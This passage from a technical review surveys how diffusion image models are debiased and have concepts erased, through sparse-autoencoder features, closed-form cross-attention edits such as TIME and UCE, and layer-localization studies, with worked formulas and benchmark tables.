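A more controlled comparison comes from Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They wanted a model of celebrity faces to generate men and women equally often. They trained an SAE with 4,096 features on the U-Net's bottleneck, using one dictionary for all steps, and trained a small classifier to predict gender from the same activations. They then scored each feature by its contribution to the classifier's prediction $F$:

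$$S_i = (s_i - s_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(s' + a(s - s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,da$$

In this model the baseline $s'$ is zero. The formula raises all the features gradually from the baseline to their actual values and adds up the classifier's sensitivity to feature $i$ along the way. Shi and colleagues scaled the 30 highest-scoring features by 1.4 to 1.5. They also tried choosing features by activation alone, and tried both selection methods on the bottleneck's original neurons:

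| What they edited | How they chose it | Distance from an even split | Fréchet Inception Distance | Similarity to the unedited image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 0.226 | 33.38 | – |
| Neurons | Activation | 0.190 | 34.27 | 0.806 |
| Neurons | Attribution | 0.072 | 41.68 | 0.860 |
| SAE features | Activation | 0.303 | 32.70 | 0.939 |
| SAE features | Attribution | 0.002 | 31.93 | 0.948 |

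The unedited distance of 0.226 corresponds to a split of about 66 to 34. Editing features preserved the picture much better than editing neurons, whichever selection method the group used. But editing features chosen by activation made the imbalance worse than it was without any edit. Finding the parts that affect gender depended mainly on the attribution method, and the SAE let the group change those parts with less damage to the picture.

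There is less evidence in large transformers that features are better units than neurons. Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, trained SAEs on FLUX.1 Schnell, a rectified-flow transformer with 12 billion parameters. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a vision-language model, to describe what a feature responded to, based on the images that activated it most strongly, and then to judge whether other images fitted the description. Features generally scored higher than neurons from the feed-forward layers, although a few neurons scored extremely well and marked coherent regions with a fixed meaning.

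That score is weak evidence of whether a feature is a useful switch. A second kind of dictionary, made from stored activations instead of trained directions, scored about as well as the SAE. Inspection showed that its features mostly marked general properties such as colour and texture, while the SAE's marked concrete objects such as hats and faces.

Steering in FLUX also depended on the prompt. An anime-style feature changed the image for "A cartoon" but not for "A person". Shabalin and colleagues suspect that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless earlier layers have already produced something related. Surkov's group also trained an SAE on layer 18 of this model but added each feature at every layer from 18 onwards, which is a stronger intervention than adding it at one layer.

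### Are features better than plain directions?

Researchers have other ways to find directions, so comparing features only with neurons makes the case for features look easier than it is. In the similarity test by Surkov's group, the first 50 principal components in the composition block scored 0.66, about the same as neurons (0.65) and well below features (0.76). RIEBench also included a steering method that transfers the whole block update inside the mask without any dictionary. Features did better in the same eight categories, but the group found this simple method highly effective, and the results from features approached those of the simple method as the group transferred more features.

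Shi and colleagues compared their method with two that learn a shift to the bottleneck: Latent Editing, which follows Kwon's approach, and Latent Direction, which learns from text prompts. These are the distances from an even split:

| Model | Attribute | Unedited | SAE features | Latent Editing | Latent Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Gender | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.003 | not tested |
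| Faces | Age | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.606 | not tested |
| Faces | Race | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.317 | not tested |
| Stable Diffusion | Gender | 0.564 | 0.046 | 0.408 | 0.305 |
| Stable Diffusion | Age | 0.752 | 0.049 | 0.682 | 0.052 |
| Stable Diffusion | Race | 0.558 | 0.401 | 0.524 | 0.175 |

On gender in the face model, a plain direction matched the sparse features and preserved the original image about as well (0.947 against 0.948). It also beat them on race in both models. The features were clearly better on gender in Stable Diffusion and on age in the face model. It is hard to predict from these results which approach will work better for a new attribute.

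### Removing a concept with one or two features

Features have worked well for removing concepts, the task for which the groups in the previous section pruned weights. In *SAeUron*, Cywiński and Deja (2025) used a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned for UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 50 styles and 20 objects. They trained two SAEs with 20,480 features each, one on a block important for styles and the other on a block important for objects. Both SAEs learned from all 50 denoising steps, whereas Tinaz and colleagues trained separate SAEs for different steps. Other SAEs track features across steps.

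For each step, Cywiński and Deja ranked features by much the same difference in shares that RIEBench uses, comparing prompts with and without the concept. They then changed a selected feature's activation $f_i$ wherever it exceeded its average:

$$f_i \;\rightarrow\; \gamma\,\mu_i\, f_i, \qquad \gamma < 0$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activation on prompts with the concept. They set the multiplier $\gamma$ to −1 for styles and tuned it between −1 and −30 for objects. Because $\gamma$ is negative, the method pushes the image away from the concept instead of only switching the feature off.

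Removing a style took one feature at each step, and removing an object took 1.9 on average. An image classifier measured the results (%), shown here with two methods that fine-tune the model's weights:

| Method | Style removed | Other styles kept | Objects kept | Object removed | Other objects kept | Styles kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 96.8 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 84.2 | 90.1 | 76.8 |
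| SalUn | 86.3 | 90.4 | 95.1 | 86.9 | 96.4 | 99.6 |
| ESD | 98.6 | 81.0 | 94.0 | 92.2 | 55.8 | 44.2 |

SAeUron had the best overall balance for styles, but SalUn was better for objects on all three measures. Removing an object with SAeUron also changed the style in nearly a quarter of images, so the object features were less cleanly separated from style than one might expect from how few there were.

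The study has no neuron baseline, so it can't show that features were necessary. One or two channels, chosen in the same way and modified just as strongly, might have produced some of the same effect. The benchmark also suits the method, because the SAEs learned from 81,600 prompts that covered exactly the objects and styles in the test, though in different wording.

### Giving a feature a name

An SAE produces thousands of unnamed features, which need not match human concepts. The gender features that Shi and colleagues found included short hair and moustaches. A "side pose" feature counted towards both gender and age, apparently because side views were common in images of older men. Scaling these features changes the proportion of men, but partly by changing how the people are posed and groomed.

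He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *CASL*, start from the names instead. They train an SAE on h-space activations, then learn a linear map for each concept from 1,000 real images. For smiling, the map turns feature activations $z$ into a bottleneck shift,

$$\Delta h = W_\Delta z + b_\Delta$$

and training adjusts it until the shift makes the picture smile, according to a CLIP loss like the one used for Asyrp. The features with the largest weights in $W_\Delta$ become the features for smiling.

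To test a feature, He and colleagues amplify it alone and pass it through the map. They score an edit by dividing the change in the intended attribute by the average change in other attributes. With one feature per concept and 32 face images per attribute, CASL had the highest ratio on all five attributes:

| Attribute | CASL | Asyrp | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 | 3.20 | 3.36 |
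| Big nose | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
| Young | 1.82 | 1.69 | 1.54 |
| Beard | 2.16 | 1.74 | 2.06 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 | 1.17 | 1.30 |

Only the lead on smiling is large. The other leads are far smaller than the reported spread of the scores, which for CASL is 0.6 to 1.2 on those attributes. The comparison also does not include neurons.

More importantly, the edit moves the activations along a column of $W_\Delta$, not along the feature's direction in the SAE's decoder. The feature determines where and how strongly the edit applies, but training fitted the column to produce a smile, so a successful edit doesn't show that the model uses this feature to draw smiles.

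He and colleagues also tested how well their chosen features identify a concept. A classifier given the top feature for smiling was right 67% of the time on a balanced set of faces, where guessing would give 50%. With 16 features it reached 99%. For a big nose, the figures were 68% and 82%. So even with supervision, one feature carries only part of the information about a concept. *SAEmnesia* (2025) similarly criticizes SAeUron, whose unsupervised training can spread a concept over several features, and uses supervised training to avoid this. *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) adds a training objective that separates features by concept.

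### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE also misses part of the activation. With 10 active features per position, the SAEs for SDXL Turbo explained 59% to 74% of the variance, depending on the block. Replacing a block's update with its reconstruction visibly altered the picture (an LPIPS distance of 0.15 to 0.26). Surkov et al., Shi et al. and Cywiński et al. all avoid this damage by applying only the change in the features and leaving the unexplained remainder in place. As a result, ablating a feature can't remove any part of a concept that lies in the remainder.

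A larger dictionary reduces reconstruction error but leaves more features to name. When He and colleagues increased the number of features from 8,192 to 262,144, the error fell from 0.093 to 0.0056. Allowing more features to be active at once also helps reconstruction, but doesn't necessarily give better units. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit from 32 to 128 active features, reconstructed images came closer to the originals, but gender balance worsened slightly, from 0.002 to 0.008.

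The layer matters as well. In FLUX, a few dozen directions account for most of the variance in the activations, and Shabalin and colleagues found that more than 99% of features died when they trained an SAE on the raw activations. Rescaling the activations so that every direction varied equally reduced this to under 30%. *Revelio* (Kim, Thomas and Ghadiyaram, 2025) uses SAEs to study how visual information differs between layers, denoising steps and architectures.

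A channel is fixed once the model is trained, but a feature depends on all these choices and on the images used to train the SAE. Cywiński and Deja tested the effect of the training images by training a style SAE on only 25 of the 50 styles. Removal succeeded 99.8% of the time for those styles but only 51% of the time for the 25 unseen styles. Removing the unseen styles also lowered the model's accuracy on other styles to 67%.

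## How is a rule rewritten in cross-attention?

Rule editing changes one layer's weights so that a chosen input produces a new output, and the change applies to every image the model makes. It requires neither units nor a dictionary of features. Bau and colleagues developed the method on GANs in 2020. Its closest successors in text-to-image models apply almost the same formula to the cross-attention layers.

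### A layer as a memory

Bau's group treated a layer's weight matrix $W$ as a store of associations. The layer takes a key vector $k$ and returns a value vector $v = Wk$. In one example from their GANs, a key holds the 512 activations at a single image position, and the value is a 3×3 patch of activations in the next layer, or 2,304 numbers. Similar places in different pictures have similar keys, so one association can act as a rule for what to draw at the top of a tower, for example.

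If all the keys were at right angles to each other, anyone could store a new value for one key without disturbing the rest. Real keys overlap, so the group looked for the least harmful change. They assume that the original matrix $W_0$ already minimises the squared error over the stored pairs $(k_i, v_i)$. The new matrix must return $v_*$ for the chosen key $k_*$ and otherwise keep that error as low as possible:

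$$W_1 = \arg\min_W \sum_i \|v_i - Wk_i\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Wk_* = v_*$$

The solution is

$$W_1 = W_0 + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^T, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W_0k_*}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^T$$

This is a rank-one update, so every row of the change is a multiple of the same vector, $C^{-1}k_*$. The output for any other key $k$ changes by $\Lambda$ times $k_*^T C^{-1}k$. The factor $C^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions that are common among ordinary keys, so most existing associations change little. Real GAN layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the group kept the direction $C^{-1}k_*$ and found $\Lambda$ by optimisation.

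To put hats on horses, a user copies a helmet from a rider in one generated image and pastes it onto a horse's head in another. The helmet supplies the value and the horse's head supplies the key. The user then marks the heads of a few other horses to show which contexts the rule should cover. The edit takes about eight seconds, and the generator then draws hats on new horses of various types and poses.

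The group also edited a church generator and measured the results over 10,000 images:

| Edit | Method | Dome pixels changed as intended | Change outside the domes (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domes to spires | Rule edit | 92.0% | 0.02 |
| Domes to spires | Fine-tuning all weights | 41.2% | 0.36 |
| Domes to trees | Rule edit | 48.7% | 0.03 |
| Domes to trees | Fine-tuning all weights | 10.2% | 0.31 |

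Another experiment compared rule editing with switching off units. The church generator sometimes drew watermarks, and a sample of 1,000 images had 64 in the middle and 26 at the bottom. Zeroing the 30 units that best matched the watermark text removed all the middle ones but left six at the bottom. Zeroing 60 units still left four and began to distort the buildings. A rank-one edit removed every watermark and changed little else. The watermark evidently corresponded better to a direction across many channels than to a set of whole channels, as one would expect if channels serve several concepts.

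### From GAN layers to words

In a text-to-image model, two matrices in each cross-attention layer, $W_K$ and $W_V$, turn a word's embedding $c$ into an attention key $W_Kc$ and an attention value $W_Vc$. These terms differ from Bau's, in which the word embedding is the key for both matrices, and the attention key and attention value are both outputs. Because the matrices are linear, a formula gives the edit without the extra optimisation that GAN layers need.

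Prompt-to-prompt editing, a technique from 2022, also edits cross-attention, but it changes a single picture and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model first generates an image from a prompt about a cat and stores the attention maps, which record how strongly each image position attends to each word. It then starts again from the same noise with "dog" in place of "cat", but uses the stored maps for the earlier part of the run. These maps preserve the layout, so a dog appears where the cat was. Users can also add a description to the prompt, or scale one word's map to strengthen or weaken that word's effect.

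Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, changed the matrices instead. They wanted to alter what Stable Diffusion 1.4 assumes when a prompt leaves something open, such as the colour of roses. Their method, TIME, takes a source prompt like "a pack of roses" and a destination prompt like "a pack of blue roses". It pairs each word of the source with the same word in the destination. "Blue" has no partner and drops out, but the text encoder has already mixed its meaning into the embedding of "roses". TIME then looks for a matrix that sends each source embedding $c_i$ to the old output for its partner $c_i^*$:

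$$\min_W \sum_i \|Wc_i - W_0c_i^*\|^2 + \lambda\,\|W - W_0\|^2$$

The second term penalises any change to the weights, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. TIME solves this separately for both matrices in all 16 cross-attention layers. These matrices contain 2.2% of the model's weights, and the edit takes about 0.4 seconds.

### The closed form, with an example

TIME's penalty resists change equally in every direction, so it gives no special protection to concepts close to the edited one. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, added a list of concepts to preserve. Their method, UCE, takes a set $E$ of embeddings to edit, each with a target output $v_i^*$, and a set $P$ of embeddings whose outputs should stay the same:

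$$L(W) = \sum_{i \in E} \|Wc_i - v_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|Wc_j - W_0c_j\|^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $W$ is zero:

$$\sum_{i \in E} (Wc_i - v_i^*)\,c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} (Wc_j - W_0c_j)\,c_j^T = 0$$

Moving the terms with $W$ to one side and multiplying by an inverse gives the new matrix:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{i \in E} v_i^*c_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} W_0c_jc_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{i \in E} c_ic_i^T + \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

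The inverse exists only if the listed embeddings span the whole embedding space. To guarantee this, the group adds the coordinate axes to the preserved set. If the axes are the only preserved vectors, with weight $\lambda$, the formula reduces to TIME.

Here is an invented example with embeddings of two numbers. Let $W_0$ be the identity matrix, so that every output initially equals its input. We want to send $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 1)$ and preserve $(0.6, 0.8)$. The formula gives

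$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & 0.48 \\ 1.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1.36 & 0.48 \\ 0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.75 \\ 1 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows what this matrix does to three prompts, with the result of TIME at $\lambda = 0.1$ for comparison:

| Prompt | Original output | After UCE | After TIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.09, 0.91) |
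| Preserved | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.05, 1.35) |
| Not listed | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.45, 0.95) | (0.07, 1.33) |

UCE meets both demands exactly, but it also changes the output for the unlisted prompt. That prompt's embedding, $(0.8, 0.6)$, equals 0.35 times the edited vector plus 0.75 times the preserved one, so any linear map that meets both demands must apply 35% of the edit to it. A real model has many more dimensions, which leaves more room to separate concepts, but an unlisted prompt still receives part of the edit if its embedding overlaps with the edited one in a direction that the preserved list doesn't cover.

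With a single edit, the UCE formula turns out to be nearly the same as the one for GANs. If $C_0 = \sum_{j \in P} c_jc_j^T$ has an inverse, then

$$W = W_0 + \frac{(v^* - W_0c)\,(C_0^{-1}c)^T}{1 + c^TC_0^{-1}c}$$

This update moves the weights in the same direction as the GAN update, with preserved words in place of stored visual contexts. The extra 1 in the denominator makes the change slightly smaller, because UCE balances the new association against the old ones, whereas Bau's group required the new one to hold exactly.

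### How well the edits work

Orgad and colleagues tested TIME on 104 edits, such as making dogs green. Each came with five related prompts that should change ("a puppy") and five nearby prompts that should not ("a cat"). CLIP decided which description each image matched better. The last column shows an unedited model that receives the right description for each case, such as "a green puppy":

| Percentage of images that are correct | Unedited | TIME | Explicit prompt |
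|---|---|---|---|
| Source prompt | 10.5 | 88.1 | 98.1 |
| Related prompts | 12.3 | 69.0 | 94.7 |
| Nearby prompts | 90.1 | 68.3 | 90.1 |

So the edit spread to many prompts it shouldn't have affected. Standard quality scores on ordinary captions barely reflected this. The Fréchet Inception Distance even improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10, and the CLIP score fell only from 31.24 to 30.88. With 82 edits made at once, the edits still worked on 89% of source images, but only 47% of images for nearby prompts stayed correct.

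Gandikota and colleagues erased concepts by redirecting them. For example, they mapped an artist's name to the old output for a general word such as "art". In one test they removed ten object classes one at a time, without naming any other objects to preserve. An image classifier's accuracy on the removed class fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while its accuracy on the other classes rose slightly, from 78.2% to 79.8%. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test and got closely matching results. ESD-u, which fine-tunes the weights outside cross-attention, left accuracy at 12.6% on the removed class and lowered it to 63.2% on the others.

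For artists, the group worked with a list of 1,000 names, erasing some and preserving the rest. These are the scores on ordinary captions:

| Artists erased | CLIP score | Change from original images (LPIPS) | Fréchet Inception Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | – | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 0.13 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 0.30 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 0.44 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 0.47 | 85.48 |

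Gandikota and colleagues suggest that the model needs a critical mass of artists to keep its general abilities. Linear algebra probably explains part of the collapse. A matrix that sends 500 independent embeddings to the same output must erase all the differences between them, which removes 499 of the 768 dimensions that word embeddings have in the first versions of Stable Diffusion.

The preserved list matters even when few artists are erased. With ten erased, the group had to preserve at least 500 others before artists on neither list stayed almost unchanged. The unlisted prompt in the example has the same problem, and the remedy is to put enough neighbours on the preserved list.

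UCE corrects gender bias by applying the formula repeatedly. It adds a little of "male" or "female" to a profession's target, generates test images, counts the genders with CLIP and adjusts the amount. Once a profession is close to an even split, UCE adds it to the preserved list so that later edits don't disturb it. On a scale where 0 is an even split and 1 is a single gender, the average over 35 professions fell from 0.67 to 0.22. TIME reached 0.44, or 0.31 with a preserved list. Doctors improved from 0.78 to 0.20 with UCE, but the method failed for some professions. Counsellors, for example, were nearly balanced at first and went from 0.06 to 0.40.

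TIME's results show that these edits are hard to control. Orgad's group had to search for a separate $\lambda$ for each profession, and the values ranged from 0.01 for housekeepers to 1,000,000 for clerks. Editing each profession separately reduced average gender bias from 0.57 to 0.28, but editing them all at once with one setting reduced it only to 0.48. Making software developers more often female also made CEOs more often female.

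Different kinds of edit can share one matrix. When Gandikota and colleagues combined style erasure, gender correction and nudity removal, the gender score was 0.27, slightly worse than with gender correction alone. Nudity fell by 58%, compared with 49% when nudity removal was the only edit.

### One edit for every denoising step

Ablating a unit in a diffusion model requires choosing the denoising steps at which to do it. Editing $W_K$ and $W_V$ avoids that choice. These matrices act only on the prompt's embeddings, which stay the same throughout the run. The attention key and value for "roses" are therefore identical at step 1 and step 50, and one change to the weights alters them at every step. Orgad and colleagues chose these matrices for this reason.

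The edit's effect on the picture can still vary from step to step. Each image position computes its query from the current noisy image, so as that image changes, so do the positions that attend to "roses" and how strongly they attend. Because the edit is active at every step, we can't infer from its success when the word mattered.

Classifier-free guidance probably amplifies these edits, because an edit to "roses" should change the prompted run much more than the run with an empty prompt. Guidance also amplifies an ablation made only in the prompted run.

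### A word instead of a visual context

Editing a rule in cross-attention resembles GAN rewriting, except that the key is a word. In Bau's horse generator, the key describes what is forming at one place in the picture, so the hat rule applies wherever a horse's head appears. If someone edited "horse" in cross-attention to mean a horse with a hat, the prompt "a knight charging into battle" might still produce a horse without one, because the prompt doesn't contain the edited word.

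*Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced sexual images from prompts that imply such content without naming it. The rate was 52% before editing and 24% after UCE. For two sets of prompts designed to defeat safeguards, it fell from 63% to 38% and from 98% to 39%. UCE had redirected certain words, but the model could still draw the content, and other words could still lead to it.

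Word edits generalise to words with similar meanings, because the text encoder gives related words similar embeddings. After TIME balanced the genders for "physician", pictures of surgeons and neurologists changed as well. "A pregnant doctor" still produced only women, because the encoder adjusts each word's embedding to the rest of the sentence. Bau's rule, by contrast, spread from one horse to another because their heads had similar activations inside the generator.

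Some visual rules have no corresponding word to edit. In the GAN work, a kitchen generator drew brighter reflections on tables when the group added windows to the walls. The group reversed this rule with a rank-one change, so that adding windows dimmed the reflections. The rule links windows to reflections, and no word in a prompt like "a kitchen" corresponds to that link.

### Longer lists and larger models

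Later methods mostly try to edit more concepts with less damage. *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes MACE, which removes up to 100 concepts by combining changes to cross-attention with small added adapters, and EMCID, which makes more than 1,000 edits. The survey also describes ReFACT, which applies a low-rank memory update to the text encoder instead.

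Sun and colleagues compared several methods on celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE extends UCE by finding prompts that bring the erased concept back and editing those too. SPEED restricts the edit to directions that interfere little with other concepts. The table gives the percentage of images in which a detector recognised the celebrity:

| Method | 10 erased: those erased | 10 erased: others | 100 erased: those erased | 100 erased: others | Time for 100 |
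|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 94.4 | 97.5 | 99.2 | 97.5 | – |
| UCE | 2.5 | 90.9 | 58.7 | 76.8 | 2.1 s |
| RECE | 0.3 | 80.0 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 25 s |
| MACE | 1.9 | 96.7 | 8.0 | 91.6 | 1,800 s |
| SPEED | 3.2 | 96.5 | 5.2 | 92.7 | 5.0 s |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.6 | 96.9 | 3.4 | 94.4 | 4.3 s |

UCE worked well for removing ten celebrities but poorly for removing 100. RECE removed all 100, but it also made most other celebrities unrecognisable. The time given for SPEED excludes some of the preparation.

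Sun and colleagues blame the way UCE changes the matrix. Adding something to $W$ alters both the lengths of its columns and the angles between them. In a small experiment with pictures of cats, halving the weights hardly mattered, while rotating all the columns together changed what the model drew for "cat". Rotating each column separately ruined the image. The group therefore multiplies $W$ by an orthogonal matrix $Q$, one that preserves lengths and angles. Its simplest version minimises

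$$\sum_{i \in E} \|QWc_i - Wc_i^*\|^2 + \sum_{j \in P} \|QWc_j - Wc_j\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad Q^TQ = I$$

This can also be solved directly, with a singular value decomposition, but an orthogonal matrix can't always make the same edit as UCE because it preserves the angles between prompts. In the two-dimensional example, the edited prompt starts 53° away from the preserved one and would have to end up 37° away. The best compromise sends the edited prompt to $(-0.14, 0.99)$ and moves the preserved one from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(0.71, 0.71)$. For long lists, the group steers the erased concepts as a set instead of matching each one to an exact target. In their tests with 100 celebrities, this reduced recognition of the erased people from 7.6% to 3.4%.

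Larger models cause separate difficulties. In *Empty SPACE*, Novello and Tonello (2026) report that the key and value matrices have 19 million weights in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 340 million in SDXL. After UCE removed Van Gogh from SDXL, CLIP still detected his style in 86% of the images generated from prompts for it. Novello and Tonello think UCE spreads many tiny changes over these larger matrices. SDXL also receives a summary of the prompt by a route outside cross-attention. UCE doesn't edit that route, which may also help the style survive.

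SPACE adds a penalty on the absolute size of every weight to the UCE objective. This pushes 80% to 90% of the cross-attention weights to exactly zero and concentrates the edit in the rest. With the penalty, the objective can't be solved in one step, so SPACE repeats a simple update 1,000 times. Recognition of Van Gogh fell to 72%, which is lower than with UCE but still far from full erasure. Recognition of Picasso, who was not a target of the edit, fell from 100% to 58%.

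### When text and image share attention

Diffusion transformers with joint attention have no separate cross-attention matrices to edit. *Group Relative Attention Guidance for Image Editing* (2025) writes their attention over the combined text and image vectors as

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{[Q_t \oplus Q_i]\,[K_t \oplus K_i]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_t \oplus V_i]$$

where $t$ stands for text, $i$ for image and $\oplus$ for joining two sequences. The text vectors now take in information from the image, as *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out, and pass it on to the next layer. The input to a later layer's text matrices therefore depends on the current picture as well as the prompt. That removes the property that made TIME's edit so simple. There is no longer one fixed embedding of "roses" to put into the formula for every layer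 and step.

According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), methods such as UCE only partly remove concepts when researchers adapt them to models like Flux. One solution is to edit the text before the model combines it with the image. Sun and colleagues did this in FLUX.1 dev by changing embedding layers, whose input depends only on the prompt. Their examples include removing Mickey Mouse while keeping Pikachu and Snoopy. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) takes a similar approach with Z-Image, a newer transformer, and trains only the layer that projects the text into the model. The paper's only evidence for Z-Image is example pictures.

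Values may be a better target than keys in the joint layers. In Flux, *Uni-AdaVD* (2026) found that swapping the values for "cat" and "dog" swapped the animals, while swapping the keys changed little. Orgad and colleagues had earlier achieved much of TIME's effect in Stable Diffusion 1.4 by editing only the value matrices. On eight validation edits, this changed 59.8% of images for related prompts as intended, compared with 67.8% when they edited both the key and value matrices.

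*Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (2026) removes celebrities, styles and nudity from the output of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 by adding a steering vector during generation. The weights stay the same, and anyone who runs the model can leave the vector out, so this is closer to painting with sparse features than to rewriting a rule.

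## Is knowledge of a concept stored in particular layers?

TIME and UCE rewrite the key and value matrices in every cross-attention layer. If a model stored all its knowledge of a concept in a few layers, an edit could change only those layers. Researchers have looked for such layers, mostly by changing a few layers and observing how the image changes. These experiments find layers that affect a concept, but they are much weaker evidence about where the model stores it.

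### Tracing a concept by restoring layers

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, adapted causal tracing from language models to Stable Diffusion 1.4. The method compares three runs:

1. The clean run uses an ordinary prompt, such as "a house in the style of Van Gogh".
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embedding of "Van Gogh", so the style disappears.
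3. The restored run is also corrupted, but the researchers copy one layer's activations into it from the clean run at every denoising step.

If the style returns, they call that layer causal. They measure the return by how well the image $x$ matches the original prompt $c$ according to CLIP:

$$\text{indirect effect} = \big|\,\mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{restored}}, c) - \mathrm{CLIP}(x_{\text{corrupted}}, c)\,\big|$$

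The group used human judgments on ten prompts per attribute to set the cut-off for counting a layer as causal, then traced objects, styles, colours and actions across 1,344 prompts.

In the U-Net, many of the 70 layers were causal, especially in the half that enlarges the image. The causal layers differed by attribute. Restoring the first self-attention layer brought back styles but not objects, colours or actions, while restoring a cross-attention layer at the bottleneck brought back only actions. Cross-attention layers mattered little overall, although the prompt enters the U-Net through them.

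The text encoder, which turns the prompt into embeddings, gave a very different result. It has 12 blocks, each with a self-attention layer and a feed-forward layer. For all four attributes, only the first self-attention layer was causal, and only at the last token of the subject.

Basu and colleagues used this finding to build an editing method, DiffQuickFix, which rewrites that layer's output matrix in under a second with essentially the same formula as TIME. They report that it is about 1,000 times faster than fine-tuning and removes concepts about as well. After an edit to update the US president, CLIP similarity to the old president fell from 0.28 to 0.23 and similarity to the new one rose from 0.22 to 0.29. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the images' similarity to the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. The same kind of edit to any of the other 11 self-attention layers had no useful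 effect.

But the U-Net could still draw the removed concepts. The prompt "starry night painting" still produced Van Gogh's style, and after an edit that replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, the tower appeared in scenes of Paris. The decisive layer in the text encoder therefore affects what a name refers to, but the ability to paint the brushstrokes is stored elsewhere.

The first layer may not be the only place to edit, even within the text encoder. *ReFACT* (2023) updates the same kind of fact through a feed-forward layer. Tracing had not identified this type of layer as causal, and DiffQuickFix's comparison did not include it. The first layer also has an advantage in tests that restore or edit a layer's output, because every later layer can build on the result.

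### What a restored layer carries

A GAN shows why restoring a layer's activations doesn't locate knowledge. Copying all of layer4's activations from a run that generated a picture with trees into another run would reproduce the first picture exactly, because nothing bypasses that layer. The same is true of every later layer, so by the standard of causal tracing, layer4 and all the layers after it would count as storing knowledge of trees.

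Skip connections make this less extreme in a U-Net, but repeated denoising adds a similar problem. Halfway through the clean run, the noisy image already contains a house in Van Gogh's style, and the activations of many layers reflect it. Copying one of those layers' activations into the corrupted run also copies information about the partly finished picture. The layer may only be passing on a style that other layers produced at earlier steps.

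One of Basu's own experiments fits this explanation. The group replaced the whole prompt embedding with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. In the example images, restoring a single convolutional block still brought the object back. The activations evidently carried enough information to draw the object without the prompt, but this doesn't show that the block's weights held that information.

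Because the restoration covers every denoising step, it also can't show when a layer mattered. A layer that introduced the style early could receive the same score as one that passed it on late. The timing probably matters, since Mazur and colleagues found in a layer-by-layer analysis that computation in a diffusion transformer shifts from depending mainly on the prompt to depending mainly on the image as denoising proceeds. Restoring a layer for only some of the steps would help distinguish early effects from late ones.

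### Changing the prompt in a few layers

*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) found that tracing did not reliably find causal layers in newer models. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still had a single causal layer in its text encoder, but SDXL and DeepFloyd had none. SDXL combines two text encoders, so restoring a layer in one may leave too much noise from the other. In the U-Net, only about 5% of SDXL's layers were causal, and DeepFloyd had no strongly causal layer.

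The group replaced tracing with a simpler intervention, LocoGen. Most cross-attention layers receive the full prompt, but a few neighbouring ones receive a prompt without the concept, such as "a painting" instead of "a house in the style of Van Gogh". If the style disappears, those few layers control it. LocoGen tries every set of $m$ neighbouring layers and picks the one that most reduces the image's CLIP match with the original prompt. For facts, it picks the set that most increases the match with the new answer.

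Groups of two to five layers were enough. The table gives the first layer of each group:

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the individual concept. Layers from 12 onwards controlled Van Gogh's style, but Monet's required layers from 16 onwards.

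Basu and colleagues report that five people rated 132 pairs of images and confirmed the effect in 92.58% of cases. Any rating above 1 counted as confirmation, on a scale from 1 (no change) to 5 (complete change). The raters gave a 4 or 5 in 87% of cases for facts, 62% for objects and only 37.5% for styles, so intervening on the chosen layers often weakened a style without removing it.

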